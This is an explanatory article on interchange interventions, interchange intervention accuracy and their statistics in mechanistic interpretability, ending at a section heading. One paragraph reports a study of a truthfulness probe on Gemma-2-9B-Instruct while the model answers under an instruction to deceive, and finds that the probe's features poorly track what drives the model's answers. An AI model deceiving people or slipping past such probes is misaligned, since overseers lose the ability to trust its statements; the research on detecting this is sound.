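# Interchange interventions and interchange intervention accuracy

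## Networks and algorithms as causal models

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with the values the same network computed on a different input, and observes the output. This tests the claim that the network follows a particular algorithm and that the replaced values play the role of one of the algorithm's variables. If the claim is right, the algorithm predicts the network's output after each swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which that prediction is correct.

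Interchange interventions are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced the method in a 2020 study of language inference. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) grounded it in causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when one causal description faithfully simplifies another. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021; published in conference proceedings in 2022) introduced interchange intervention accuracy.

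### What a network holds while it runs

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. After training, the weights are fixed, and only the numbers passing through the network change from one input to the next. These numbers are called activations. Those between the input and the output are called hidden activations, which is a little misleading because anyone with a copy of the network can read them all.

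Most current language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold one vector, a list of numbers, for each token at each layer. The base version of BERT, a language model used in the early interchange studies, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 240 vectors, or about 184,000 numbers. To test a claim about BERT, an experimenter has to specify which of these numbers the claim concerns. The chosen set is called a site, and it might be the vector at one layer and token or only part of that vector.

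Two kinds of component do the work in each layer. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there. In simplified form, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

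The vector at layer 10 is the sum of everything that earlier components have written for that token. Something written at layer 3 stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, even if no later component uses it.

### Right answers by an unknown route

Suppose a network takes in three numbers and always outputs their sum. Stanford AI Lab uses this example to introduce the problem that correct outputs don't reveal how a network computes them. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, start with the last two, or add all three in a single step. These procedures give identical answers on every input, so checking its outputs can't show which one the network uses. An interchange intervention is meant to test whether the network reaches its answers through a given intermediate quantity, such as the sum of the first two numbers.

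Every weight in a neural network is available, so a person could follow each multiplication from input to output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an account at that level is complete but leaves a human reader with no grasp of the principle at work. Full access does make a network unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher can set an internal value and rerun the network with a few lines of code, whereas a meteorologist can't set the air pressure over France and rerun the afternoon.

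### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a description that fits both, and causal models provide one. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. The models relevant here have input variables, which the user sets, intermediate variables, and output variables. No variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables, so the input values determine the values of all the others.

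Here is the first procedure for adding three numbers, written as a causal model with inputs X, Y and Z:

- P = X + Y (the partial sum)
- W = Z (the third number, carried along)
- O = P + W (the output)

On the input (1, 2, 3), P is 3, W is 3 and O is 6.

A neural network fits the same definition. Each neuron is a variable whose possible values are the real numbers, and its mechanism is the weighted sum and nonlinear function that produce its activation. The resulting model may have millions of variables, while the adding procedure has six. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this description to Alpaca, a language model with billions of weights.

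Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe one task as both an algorithm and a neural network. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm has four input variables, one per shape, two intermediate variables that record whether each pair matches, and an output that compares those two records. The network represents each shape as two arbitrary numbers, such as 0.682 and 0.333, so it has eight input neurons. These are followed by layers of eight hidden neurons and then two output neurons. The network answers True when the "True" neuron has the larger value. None of the network's variables is explicitly defined as recording whether the first pair matches. Whether some group of neurons plays that role is a causal question, and answering it requires an intervention.

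An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For example, if the experimenter runs the adding procedure on (1, 2, 3) and sets P to 20, X and Y are still 1 and 2, because P has no influence on them, but the output becomes 20 + 3 = 23. A common notation for the altered model is M with the subscript P ← 20, where M is the original. In a network, the experimenter overwrites some activations partway through the computation and runs the later layers on the result.

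Interventions matter because they distinguish procedures that give the same output for every input. If a network sums three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to the result, changing that intermediate result must change the answer by the same amount. A network that adds all three at once has no such intermediate result to change.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The high-level model is the algorithm proposed as an explanation, which in the running example is the adding procedure with P and W. The algorithm doesn't specify where in the network to look, so a testable hypothesis also needs an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a site in the network. An alignment replaces the claim "the network computes x + y", which is too vague to test, with one that an experiment can refute, such as "the activation of this hidden neuron plays the role of P".

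An alignment can pair one variable with several neurons. In the shape-matching network, the variable for the first pair goes with four neurons of the first hidden layer, and the variable for the second pair goes with the other four. The second hidden layer is left unpaired because the algorithm has no variable for it. A high-level model is supposed to leave things out, and a densely connected network can turn out to follow an algorithm with only a few connections. An alignment must also translate inputs and outputs, for instance by specifying which pair of numbers stands for a triangle and that the output neuron with the larger value gives the answer.

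Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of that network by hand so that the alignment would hold. With a trained network, nobody knows the right alignment in advance, and there are very many candidates because a site can be any part of a vector or any collection of vectors. In their 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues narrowed the choice to tokens where each variable might plausibly be, then tried dozens of locations for each one. A failed test may therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, or that it is right but the experimenter tested the wrong locations.

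Testing an alignment takes two inputs, called the base and the source. The experimenter runs the network on the base input, but replaces some of its internal values with the corresponding values from a run on the source input. The experimenter then makes the matching swap in the high-level model and checks whether the two outputs agree. In the ideal case, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network, which means that each variable in the model can be paired with a separate group of the network's neurons so that intervening on the group always has the same effect as intervening on the variable.

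### Why reading a value is not enough

An older and easier way to look for an intermediate quantity is to use a probe, a classifier, usually a very simple one, trained to predict the quantity from a network's activations. To look for x + y, one would run the adding network on many inputs, record the activations at some site, and label each recording with the true value of x + y. One would then train the probe to predict the label and test it on fresh inputs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about x + y.

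They may contain it without the network using it. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three digits x, y and z, computes three hidden values from them, and outputs a weighted sum of those values. The table shows the weights, with the input (2, 5, 1) as an example.

| Hidden value | Weights on x, y, z | What it holds | On input (2, 5, 1) | Weight in the output |
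|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0 | x + y | 7 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1 | x + y + z | 8 | 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | z | 1 | 0 |

The output is 0 × 7 + 1 × 8 + 0 × 1 = 8, which is correct, and the network is correct on every other input too. Suppose a researcher believes that the network adds x and y, keeps z separate, and then combines the sum with z. A probe finds x + y with perfect accuracy and hardly needs training, because the hidden value is x + y. Another probe finds z, also perfectly. The probes therefore confirm everything the hypothesis predicts about what the network contains.

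The hypothesis is false. Overwriting the 7 with 100 leaves the output at 8, and so does overwriting the 1 with 100. Overwriting the 8 with 100 changes the output to 100. This network adds all three digits in one step, and the two quantities that the probes found have no effect on its output. A better probe would not help, because these probes are already perfect. A probe measures only how activations vary with the input, not what the rest of the network does with them.

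In this example, someone set two of the output weights to zero on purpose, but evidence suggests that trained networks can also carry quantities they don't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model had picked the wrong candidate answer, a probe on the final layer could still identify the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

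Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened on the activations that a probe takes as input. The probe detected truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while the model judged factual statements True or False under an instruction to deceive. The researchers split the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Then they deleted some features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own answer flipped 13% of answers when 16 features were removed and 27% when 54 were. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other,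 the gap shrank to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only features, so the probe-only features did have some effect. But a feature's weight in the probe poorly predicted how much the model relied on it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black rectangles on a grid, which it learned to do without error. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and reads its final answer from one extra token. In the last layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count no longer changed the prediction. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by this stage attention has stopped passing information from the patches to the answer token,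 so information in the patches can no longer affect the prediction.

Huang and Chang's results for the middle layers show that probes can also miss information the network uses. Probes had low accuracy on the object patches in those layers, so a researcher relying on probe accuracy would have stopped examining them. But when Huang and Chang copied the activations for one object in a two-object image onto the same object in a one-object image, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2.

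## Swapping one internal value between two runs

Overwriting a hidden value with 100 can show that a network uses the value, but it doesn't show what the value stands for. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance how a site represents a partial sum of 9. It might hold the number 9, or −0.37, or a pattern across 768 numbers. An experimenter who wants to set the partial sum to 9 therefore doesn't know what value to write in. An interchange intervention solves this problem by taking the value from the network itself. The experimenter runs the network on an input whose first two numbers add to 9 and copies whatever appears at the site.

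### The procedure

Geiger and colleagues defined the operation exactly in 2022. Their definition uses a function GetVals(M, input, V), which returns the values that the variables V take when the model M runs on an input. Out stands for the output variables:

IntInv(M, base, source, V) = GetVals(M_{V ← GetVals(M, source, V)}, base, Out)

Read from the inside out, the formula amounts to four steps:

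1. Run the model on the source input and record the values of V.
2. Run the model on the base input, but hold V at the recorded values.
3. Let everything that depends on V compute as usual.
4. Read the output.

M can be either the network or the algorithm, so the same formula defines both of the swaps whose outputs the experimenter compares.

An interchange intervention copies a value in one direction, from source to base, although the word "interchange" suggests a two-way trade. Exchanging the roles of the two inputs therefore gives a different experiment. If the same input is both base and source, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its ordinary output.

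### A worked example

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network follows the adding procedure described earlier, in which P = X + Y, and that a site called L1 corresponds to P.

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm computes P = 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Holding P at 9 while the algorithm runs on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network must also output 12 when the experimenter copies L1's activation from the source run into the base run. Neither input gives 12 on its own, since their sums are 6 and 15.

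The table shows what the same swap does in five networks, all of which add three numbers correctly.

| What L1 holds | What the rest of the network adds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | z | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x | y + z | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| x + y + z | nothing | 15 |
| x + y, which the output ignores | x + y + z | 6 |
| 2z | x + y − z | 12 + 0 = 12 |

The last network gives the predicted answer even though its L1 has nothing to do with x + y. Agreement on one pair is therefore weak evidence. It rules out hypotheses that predict a different number, but a wrong hypothesis can predict the right number by coincidence. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) shows that the hypothesis is wrong for this network, because the algorithm still gives 12 while the network now gives 14. The strength of the evidence from an agreement depends on which rival hypotheses predict a different output for that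 pair.

Agreement on every pair is far stronger. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and so 1,000,000 ordered pairs of base and source, which a computer can test quickly for a network this small. If all the pairs agree, every change to P in the algorithm has an equivalent change to L1 in the network, subject to a condition on how L1's activations are interpreted.

A single failed pair is enough to refute the exact claim for that alignment. Geiger and colleagues give an example in their 2022 paper with a tiny network that computes logical AND, meaning that it should answer True only when both of its inputs are True. Counting True as 1 and False as 0, the network computes two hidden values:

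- h1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- h2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network answers True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. The totals for the four possible inputs are 1.05, 0.5, 0.55 and 0, so the network is always right. The hypothesis pairs h1 with a variable that records the first input and h2 with a variable that records the second.

When the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, False), swapping h1 gives different results in the algorithm and the network. In the algorithm, the first variable becomes True and the second is already True, so the output is True. In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.5, so the total is 0.95 and the output is False. Each hidden value includes a small contribution from the other input, and on (True, True) the total exceeds 1 only because of those contributions. Both are missing after the swap. No ordinary input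 could reveal this, because none produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.5.

If the network makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, a failed swap may reflect one of those mistakes rather than a wrong algorithm or a wrong site.

In the fourth network in the table, the one with the misleading probe results, the swap leaves the output at 6. The algorithm predicted 12, so the pair fails, which suggests that the site is idle but doesn't prove it. In the AND network, for example, no swap of h1 can change the answer when the base is (False, False), since h2 is then 0 and h1 never exceeds 0.5. With other bases, swapping h1 can change it. An unchanged output can also match the algorithm's prediction. If the source is (2, 1, 9), its partial sum is 3, the same as the base's, so the algorithm predicts 6 and an idle site passes the test.

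### How activations get their meaning

To compare the two swaps, the experimenter must treat the activation copied into L1 as standing for a particular value of P. Under the rule Geiger and colleagues set out in 2025, an activation stands for the value that the variable takes when the algorithm runs on the same input. L1's activation on (4, 5, 6) therefore stands for 9, because P is 9 on that input. The experimenter specifies only how inputs and outputs translate between the two models. Running both models on the same inputs determines what the internal activations stand for, so an activation that no input produces has no interpretation.

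Several activations can share one interpretation. In the AND network, h1 can be 0, 0.05, 0.45 or 0.5. The first two values count as False and the last two as True. The same thing happens in language models. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable that records the relation between two words. The variable has the same value for "flowers" and "plants" as for "dance" and "move", because the first word in each pair is narrower than the second. A network will probably hold different vectors for the two pairs, and the hypothesis requires those vectors to have the same effect when swapped into another run.

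The rule fails if the same activation has to be interpreted as two different values. Suppose L1 holds 2z, as in the last row of the table. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (1, 1, 6) both set L1 to 12, but P is 9 for the first and 2 for the second. Geiger and colleagues conclude that in such a case the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

In the adder, swaps will expose the problem. If two source inputs produce the same activation at L1, swapping in either one has the same effect on the network. But if their partial sums differ, the algorithm gives a different answer for each, so at least one of the swaps must fail.

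Other algorithms lack this guarantee. For example, an algorithm might compute x + y, add z, and report only whether the total is odd or even. A network could store only whether x + y is odd or even at L1, and its output would still match the algorithm's after every swap. But its activation for "odd" would have to stand for 1, 3, 5 and every other odd sum. The network satisfies the 2022 definition of abstraction, which compares only outputs, but the 2025 rule can't assign each activation a single meaning. Here the swaps support a coarser algorithm whose variable records only whether x + y is odd or even.

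### From full agreement to constructive abstraction

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues argues that if every swap agrees, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The argument is easiest to follow for one variable at a time. Leaving out W, which only carries z along, turns the adding procedure into P = X + Y and O = P + Z. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Inputs and outputs translate. Each digit has its own representation at the network's input, and a fixed rule turns the network's output into a number.
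2. Every value of P can occur. Each partial sum from 0 to 18 arises from at least one input, so there is always an activation that stands for it.
3. No activation at L1 stands for two different partial sums.
4. For every base and source, swapping L1 in the network gives the same output as swapping P in the algorithm.

Suppose we set P to any value p while the algorithm runs on (x, y, z), so that it outputs p + z. Some input has the partial sum p, and its activation at L1 represents only p. Copying that activation into the network's run on (x, y, z) is one of the swaps for which the network's output matched the algorithm's, so the network also outputs p + z. Every intervention on P therefore has a counterpart at L1 with the same effect, as constructive abstraction requires. The network must also be correct when no activation is swapped, because the million pairs include each input paired with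 itself.

To restore W, the experimenter repeats the test with a second site, L2, that is supposed to hold z. The 2021 paper treats the two sets of swaps as sufficient evidence for the whole algorithm. But if other parts of the network also influence the output, agreement at each site separately doesn't guarantee agreement when both change at once. Checking for joint agreement requires swaps from several sources. For the shape-matching task, Geiger and colleagues count 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 single-source swaps and 81³ = 531,441 swaps with two sources.

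If the argument holds, we know both what L1 encodes and what the network does with it. We can also distinguish the information that matters at L1 from the information that is merely present. For example, L1 might hold x + y + 0.01z, while the rest of the network adds 0.99z and the translation rule rounds the output to the nearest whole number. Swapping the L1 value from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 9.06 + 2.97 = 12.03, which rounds to 12, and the error is never large enough to change the rounded answer. Anyone could read z from the decimals at L1, but for the rounded output, L1 plays the role of x + y alone.

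Geiger and colleagues also use the link between agreement and abstraction to train networks. For each swap, they penalize the network according to how far its output is from the algorithm's. No penalty can be negative, so if the total is zero, every penalty is zero. As long as a zero penalty implies matching outputs, the trained network then satisfies their definition of abstraction. A network can also satisfy the definition before the total reaches zero. After a single training step, the AND network agreed with the algorithm on every swap, but some penalty remained because the penalty depends on the network's raw scores and not only on its final answer.

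### Only values the network reaches

A swap can only give a site a value that the network produces there on some input. When the inputs are digits, the adder's partial sum never exceeds 18, so no swap can show what happens when L1 holds 20. A network that works normally while L1 is at most 18 but outputs 0 whenever L1 is larger would pass all million swaps. If an experimenter set L1 to 20 by hand, this network would output 0 whatever z was, whereas in the algorithm the output depends on z for every partial sum.

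Whether this counts against the abstraction depends on the definition. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who introduced the modern form of constructive abstraction in 2019, required every possible setting of a site to correspond to some value of the variable. Geiger and colleagues relaxed this requirement to allow settings that correspond to no value.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the weaker relation interchange abstraction. They show that it is constructive abstraction with the values at each site limited to those that arise when the network runs on some input. Their definition also covers swaps at several sites that receive values from different sources. Full agreement on swaps therefore establishes interchange abstraction, but constructive abstraction also requires the network to behave correctly for values it never produces.

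The restriction applies only to the values at the site, so a swap can put the network as a whole in a state that no ordinary run produces. For example, when L1 holds the activation from (4, 5, 6) during a run on (1, 2, 3), the first two inputs add up to 3 but the partial sum is 9. Swaps therefore test much more than ordinary runs do, though less than setting a site to arbitrary values would.

Lorenz and Tull suggest that the restricted relation may be the more natural one for explaining how a network handles its usual inputs. The difference matters when someone uses the explanation to control the network. Adding a fixed vector to a site, or replacing its value with an average over many inputs, can produce activations that no swap has tested. New inputs can do the same. If the adder received numbers above 9, L1 could hold partial sums above 18, and even a million successful swaps on digits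 would not show how the network handles those sums.

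## Interchange intervention accuracy as a score

Complex trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the share that they do pass, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### The 2022 formula

Geiger and colleagues defined IIA in 2022 for one high-level variable V at a time:

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1[ IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))) ], summed over all inputs b and s

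H is the high-level model, N is the network, and n is the number of possible inputs. IntInv is the swap with base b and source s, and Π(V) is the site that the alignment pairs with V. The indicator 1[...] equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they don't, so the formula gives the fraction of the n² ordered pairs (b, s) for which the two sides match.

The output map κ turns the network's raw output into an answer to compare with the algorithm's. It is often argmax, which picks the answer with the highest score. For language models, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) counts a swap as a success if the highest-scoring token is the one the algorithm predicts.

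Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the formula uses only the algorithm's answer after each swap, not its variables or mechanisms. Two algorithms that give the same answers after every swap therefore receive the same score.

### A network that is always right but scores 81.25%

The AND network from the previous section is small enough to score by hand. Its hidden value h1 is supposed to record the first input, and h2 the second.

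After a swap, one hidden value comes from the source and the other from the base. The table gives h1 + h2 for every combination, with T for True and F for False. The network outputs True if the sum is greater than 1.

| | h2 from (T, T) = 0.55 | h2 from (T, F) = 0.05 | h2 from (F, T) = 0.50 | h2 from (F, F) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 from (T, T) = 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.00 (fails) | 0.50 |
| h1 from (T, F) = 0.45 | 1.00 (fails) | 0.50 | 0.95 (fails) | 0.45 |
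| h1 from (F, T) = 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| h1 from (F, F) = 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |

The algorithm predicts True when the input that supplies h1 begins with T and the input that supplies h2 ends with T. Four cells meet that condition, but the network outputs True in only one of them. Two of the others have a sum of exactly 1, and the network outputs True only when the sum is greater than 1.

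Each cell covers two swaps. For example, copying h1 from (T, F) into a run on (F, T) gives the sum 0.95, and so does copying h2 from (F, T) into a run on (T, F). The 16 cells therefore cover all 32 swaps, 16 for each variable. Three swaps fail for each variable, which leaves 26 successes out of 32, or 81.25%.

The four cells on the diagonal, where both hidden values come from the same input, are the network's ordinary runs. All four are correct, so the network has perfect behavioural accuracy despite its imperfect IIA.

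The score depends on details that don't affect the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs. If the output map counted a tie as True, only the two swaps with a sum of 0.95 would fail, and IIA would rise to 30/32, or 93.75%. The network's answers to the four ordinary inputs would stay the same, because none of them produces a tie.

The 26 successes are also less impressive than they look. The algorithm predicts False for 24 of the 32 swaps, and the network gets all of those right. It gets only two of the eight True cases right, and in those two the base and source are the same input. Even a site with no effect on the output would score 75% on these pairs, so the score depends heavily on which pairs are chosen.

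Researchers also differ in how they combine scores for several variables. Chang and colleagues report the average IIA over all of them. In the AND network, each variable scores 13/16, so the average is 81.25%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every variable. Three pairs fail for each variable in the AND network, and no pair fails for both, so six of the 16 pairs fail under this rule and the score is 10/16, or 62.5%.

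### Choosing which swaps count

The 2022 formula gives every ordered pair equal weight. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues replaced the sum with an average over any probability distribution P that the experimenter chooses:

IIA = E over i drawn from P of 1[ translated output of N under i = output of H under the matching intervention ]

Here i is an intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm, and E is the expected value. If P is uniform over all single-source swaps for one variable, the result is the 2022 formula. P can also include swaps from several sources or give more weight to inputs that are common in practice. An IIA figure is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies P.

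If P includes only swaps whose base and source are the same input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. This share equals the network's behavioural accuracy if the algorithm always gives the right answer.

With n inputs, same-input pairs make up 1/n of the pairs in the 2022 formula. That is a quarter of the pairs for the AND network and one in 1,000 for a network that adds three digits. Ordinary performance therefore contributes almost nothing directly to the score when the input set is large.

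Behavioural accuracy can be higher or lower than IIA. In one of the 2022 experiments, each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The algorithm had a variable for each digit, and the alignment paired each variable with one quadrant of an early layer in an image-recognition network. After ordinary training, the network answered 99.10% of the training inputs correctly and had an IIA of 88.80%. The researchers had kept certain digits in certain positions out of the training set. On the test set, behavioural accuracy fell to 0%, but IIA was still 20.60%. When they also trained the network on swaps, its test scores rose to 93.93% for behaviour and 94.85% for IIA.

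The same paper reports an even wider gap for BERT on a language inference task. The researchers gave BERT extra training examples, made by replacing a phrase in one example with a phrase from another. Its behavioural accuracy became nearly perfect, but its IIA remained very low.

In the 2025 framework, IIA is one of many ways to measure approximate abstraction. Such a measure needs a distribution of interventions, a rule for comparing the two models' results and a statistic that summarizes the comparisons. IIA compares only final outputs, scores each comparison as 1 or 0, and takes the average. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers use the largest error over all interventions. If each swap is scored only as right or wrong, this worst-case measure gives the same result for one failure in a million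 swaps as for a million failures. An average distinguishes the two, but it can hide a rare type of swap that always fails.

### Estimating the score from a sample

The number of ordered pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. A set of 10,000 inputs gives 100 million pairs, and each requires a run of the network. Researchers therefore usually test a random sample of pairs, and the IIA they report is an estimate of the score over the whole distribution.

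Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to attach a margin of error to such estimates. The simplest method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent results is likely to fall from its expected value. Suppose the experimenter decides in advance to test m swaps and draws each one independently from the chosen distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

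|estimated IIA − true IIA| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. A margin of 2 percentage points requires m ≥ 3.69 / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 swaps. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many, about 18,400. With 1,000 swaps, the margin is 4.3 points. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the total number of possible pairs, so 4,600 swaps are enough for a large language model as well as for a small classifier.

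Hoeffding's inequality holds for any results between 0 and 1, so its margin is wider than necessary when nearly all the results are the same. If 950 of 1,000 swaps succeed, it gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points, while the usual normal approximation gives about 1.4. Asiaee notes that exact binomial intervals are another option, since each swap either succeeds or fails.

The calculation also assumes that the swaps are independent. If an experimenter samples 100 inputs and tests all 10,000 ordered pairs, each input appears in 199 of them, so one unusual input can affect many results. Treating the pairs as 10,000 independent observations would make the margin too small. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) compared 134 configurations of AI coding agents and found that the confidence interval more than doubled in width once the calculation accounted for configurations appearing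 in many pairs. The same problem affects IIA, though the increase could be larger or smaller. The problem disappears if the claim concerns only the 100 sampled inputs, because testing every pair then gives the exact score.

### Checking the score while the test is running

Experimenters often look at the results after a few hundred swaps and decide whether to continue. This invalidates the Hoeffding interval, whose guarantee holds only if the number of swaps is chosen in advance. Suppose the true IIA is 90% and an experimenter hopes to show that it is higher. If they recalculate the interval after every 100 swaps and stop as soon as it lies entirely above 90%, each check is another chance for a lucky run to produce a false result.

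Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* considers researchers who compare two equally effective treatments repeatedly as patients' results come in, each time using a test with a 5% error rate. Their chance of falsely finding a difference at least once is 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 37% after 100. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a rate of 37.6% in a simulation with 100 checks. Errors would accumulate more slowly with Hoeffding's wider intervals, but the formula would no longer justify a claim of 95% confidence.

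A confidence sequence solves the problem by giving a new interval after every observation, with a 95% probability that all of the intervals contain the true value. The experimenter can then check as often as they like and stop for any reason. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) constructed sequences less than twice as wide as ordinary large-sample intervals.

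Asiaee describes a simple version that divides the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points. After m swaps, it uses Hoeffding's formula with a smaller error rate, δ_m = 6δ/(π²m²). These rates add up to δ, however long the experiment continues. The smaller error rates make the interval wider. After 4,600 swaps, the margin is 4.8 points instead of 2, and reaching 2 points takes about 31,000 swaps.

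Asiaee's second method, based on betting, needs far fewer swaps when the results are nearly all the same. To test whether the true IIA could be 90%, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each swap at odds that would be fair if it were. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.05 after a success and by 0.55 after a failure. If the true IIA is 90%, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The probability that the $1 ever grows to $20 is then at most 5%, so if it does, the experimenter can reject 90%. Repeating this test for every possible IIA leaves an interval of values that haven't been rejected.

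If every swap succeeds, the gambler reaches $20 after 62 swaps, because 1.05⁶² is just over 20. Asiaee's procedure starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it as results arrive. For a model that agreed perfectly with the network, it took 64 swaps to establish an IIA of at least 90%, while the simple Hoeffding sequence took 889.

### What the intervals showed in practice

Asiaee tested these methods on a network that recognizes handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network, which kept up to 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. The score works the same way for these models as it does for algorithms that a person could read. For each swap, Asiaee took two images and gave every retained unit the same chance of receiving its value from the second image. He then checked whether the original and compressed networks chose the same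 digit.

The table compares three compressed networks with 256 retained units. The first two columns give the estimated IIA when each unit had a 50% or 10% chance of being swapped. The last two give the number of swaps needed to establish an IIA of at least 90% in the 10% condition.

| How Asiaee compressed the layer | IIA at 50% | IIA at 10% | Swaps needed, Hoeffding | Swaps needed, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
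| Removed the units that varied least | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merged units with learned linear maps | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removed units at random | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The choice of swaps affected IIA much more than sampling error did. For the best compressed network, IIA was 99.0% when the swaps changed about a tenth of the retained units, but 68.9%, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, when they changed about half. Reporting only one of these scores could make the same network look almost perfect or quite poor.

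The type of interval affected which conclusions the data supported. In the 50% condition, Asiaee used the same swaps to compare the network with merged units to the one with randomly removed units. The merged network agreed with the original network 3.3 points more often. The Hoeffding margin for this difference was 6.7 points, so the result was compatible with no difference. The betting margin was 1.6 points, small enough to show that the merged network did better.

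To check the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 trials in which the experimenter looked at the result every ten swaps and stopped at the first interval that excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true score in 96.6% of trials, and the Hoeffding intervals in all of them. Both methods met the 95% target, but the Hoeffding intervals were much wider than necessary.

An experimenter may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. A simple average would then underestimate IIA, because failures would be overrepresented. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one, so that the average again estimates the original score. In his tests, though, targeted sampling saved no time on average. Establishing an IIA of at least 90% for the best compressed network took 131 swaps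 with targeted sampling and 64 with random sampling. In a separate test of how quickly each method could show that a score was below 70%, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 swaps, compared with 88 for random sampling.

The same intervals apply to graded scores that lie between 0 and 1. Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2 Small's normal behaviour returned when he restored the activations of 13 attention heads in a run on an altered prompt. The average was 97.2%. Establishing that it was at least 90% took 102 runs with betting intervals and 1,875 with Hoeffding intervals.

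### Picking the best of many sites

Searching for the right alignment adds another source of error. Suppose an experimenter tests 50 sites and reports the one with the highest IIA. That score is probably high partly by chance, so an ordinary 95% interval for it is too optimistic. One remedy Asiaee recommends is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error, δ, among the sites. With 50 sites, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.001 for each, and a Hoeffding margin of 2 points then requires about 9,500 swaps per site instead of 4,600.

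Testing the best-scoring site on new pairs often takes less work. Chang and colleagues use three separate sets of pairs: one to find promising sites, one to choose among them and set the strength of the intervention, and one to measure the final IIA. Because the last set isn't used in the search, luck in the first two can't inflate the reported score.

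## Choosing input pairs and working out the expected answers

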